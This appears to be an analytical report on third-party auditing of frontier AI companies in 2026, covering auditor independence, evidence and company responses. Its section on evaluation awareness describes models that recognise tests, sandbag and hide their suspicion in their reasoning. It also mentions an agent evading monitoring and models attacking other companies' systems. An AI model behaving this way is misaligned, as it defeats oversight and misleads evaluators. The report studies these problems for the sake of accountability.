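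A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid has a large effect on what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) studied factories that had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The problem could be worse for AI, because a model's safety is harder to measure than pollution, so a favourable judgement would be harder to prove wrong.

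Developers already have considerable influence over outside tests. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates companies' safety practices, asked developers how they used external evaluators. Google DeepMind paid its evaluators, and its own experts rated the severity of the evaluators' findings and wrote the reports. xAI said it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the testers. Paying evaluators is reasonable, but outsiders can't judge an evaluator's independence without knowing who it is.

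Amodei's September essay proposed going beyond ordinary testing by having evaluators work inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could still remove information that was proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

Two critics interviewed by Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* thought this arrangement would compromise the evaluators. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, worried that evaluators would befriend the staff and then find it harder to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" and expected decisions about redactions to be political and commercial. Boeing employees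 who acted for the FAA were in a more extreme version of this position, because Boeing also paid their salaries.

But evaluators who stay outside may learn too little. Chiodo himself says auditors mostly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, and such experts are scarce. A company could reduce the risk of capture by rotating evaluators and letting someone else decide disputes over redactions, but this wouldn't fix the shortage of experts.

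### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make outside evaluators' results useful now that important companies have promised them access. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the science doesn't yet support much of the talk about verifying and auditing. An accountant can check whether a company has the cash it claims, but AI companies mostly make safety claims too vague to confirm or refute, and there is no accepted method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control.

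Cotra therefore wants outsiders to investigate open questions, as scientists do, and to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then reach their own conclusions and learn which evaluators were good. If evaluators released only a verdict, readers would have to trust their judgement, and a company could choose an evaluator known to be friendly. Competing companies, which find it hard for social and legal reasons to share detailed information privately, could also use the published evidence to copy each other's safety methods.

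METR tried to work this way when it investigated the Hugging Face incident, though it did not publish its prompts or code. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, since a full account of how an agent evaded monitoring would help others repeat it. The December terms, as reported, do not settle these issues. An auditor who reports only to a board committee would give outsiders little more evidence than they have now.

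### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for signs that outside evaluations change what companies do. They collected 449 reports on leading models that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. According to the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, the reports contained 1,120 separate findings, 179 of which met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response from the company.

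A change counted as a response only if it was public and the company said the finding had prompted it, so a company that quietly fixed a problem would look the same as one that ignored it. Companies have some reason to fix problems quietly, because describing a new safeguard can help people get around it. They also had little time to respond to the latest findings. The true share of ignored findings is therefore probably below 86%, but nobody outside the companies can work out how far below.

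The researchers found that 40 of 211 findings had influenced government policy, but only one of those cases involved binding action. They contrast AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, transport, energy and finance, and recommend formal procedures to make companies respond and to check that they have fixed the problem. OpenAI's wider monitoring shows that a company can make a public change after outsiders examine it, but the December terms set no deadline for a company to answer its auditor.

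### Tests that the model recognises

Some tests have also become harder to interpret because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or deliberately perform worse to seem less capable (sandbagging). IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes growing evidence that models sometimes act on such suspicions, and reports Apollo Research's finding that leading models can reliably tell records of tests from records of real use.

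In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. It reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended.

The 3/n rule gives an idea of how much this could weaken the evidence. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without misbehaving. If real use resembles the tests, its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. But suppose the model suspects it is being tested in 96% of them, and always behaves well when it does. Then only the other 40 tests provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and they rule out only failure rates above about 7.5%, a limit 25 times as high.

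This is a worst case. A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else. If it had the same suspicion equally often in real use, the tests would still be representative in this respect. But developers would have to show this. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes behaved worse when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, which is a reason not to assume that the tests are representative.

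Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models kept attacking partly because they gave too little weight to signs that the systems were real. A model that has learned to treat strange situations as tests may do harm when one is real. Suspicion may instead have improved behavior in the UK institute's replays, where newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that they were being tested. Part of that improvement might therefore disappear outside the laboratory.

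Evaluators can sometimes tell that a model suspects it is being tested by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Apollo Research (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all voiced such suspicions, and it expects more capable models to be better at hiding them. There are already signs that the reasoning is becoming less informative. In August the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who they seemed to be talking to. The models tended to be more cautious with people who appeared to work at AI companies, although the average effect was small. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but the lab's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that the reasoning of newer models no longer showed this.

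Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it does not think it is being watched. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use do not help people anticipate new problems. Both seem right. Ordinary use provides the most representative evidence available, but rare dangers hardly ever appear in it, which is why people run tests. Interpretability research might eventually show whether a model suspects it is being tested, without relying on what it writes. For now, an auditor who reports that a model passed its tests should also report how often it seemed to suspect it was being tested.

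### Why scrutiny increased

Outside evaluation of leading models was well established before July 2026. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations in partnership with developers going back to early 2025 and beyond, and a joint risk assessment exercise in February and March 2026. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published in May 2026, gives advice on designing such evaluations. The European code, the American disclosure laws and the federal government's voluntary reviews also existed before July.

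Growing capability probably explains much of this earlier scrutiny. The June order covered the most advanced models and concerned national security, and Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because it was so good at finding software flaws. Nobody waited for a disaster in either case. This supports the rival prediction, though capability seems to have attracted the attention rather than commercial success.

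After July, scrutiny spread from the models to the companies that run them. Outsiders investigated an incident and tested a company's internal monitoring, and all six signatories of the accord agreed to hire auditors. Visible failure seems to explain this change best. The change came within weeks of the disclosures, and the controls promised in December target the kind of behaviour the companies had disclosed. The models' growing abilities were also necessary, since a model must be able to hack to break into anyone's systems, but similar abilities had not led to an agreement on audits in the spring.

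Law was a weaker cause. The European penalties that became possible in August may have made companies take outside evaluation more seriously, but they do not explain why two companies slowed their training. In the United States, the threat of future law may have mattered more than any law in force. On the day of the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Companies that expect regulation have a reason to offer something milder first. Politics also played a part, because Americans were worried about AI and many communities opposed new data centres.

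These causes are difficult to separate because everything happened within about five months. The failures were also very easy to recognise, which seems significant. When a model breaks into another company's systems, that company may notice, and nobody can mistake the break-in for good performance. A model that gave slightly worse advice to millions of people, or did careless safety research, could cause more harm without producing any single event for a company to disclose.
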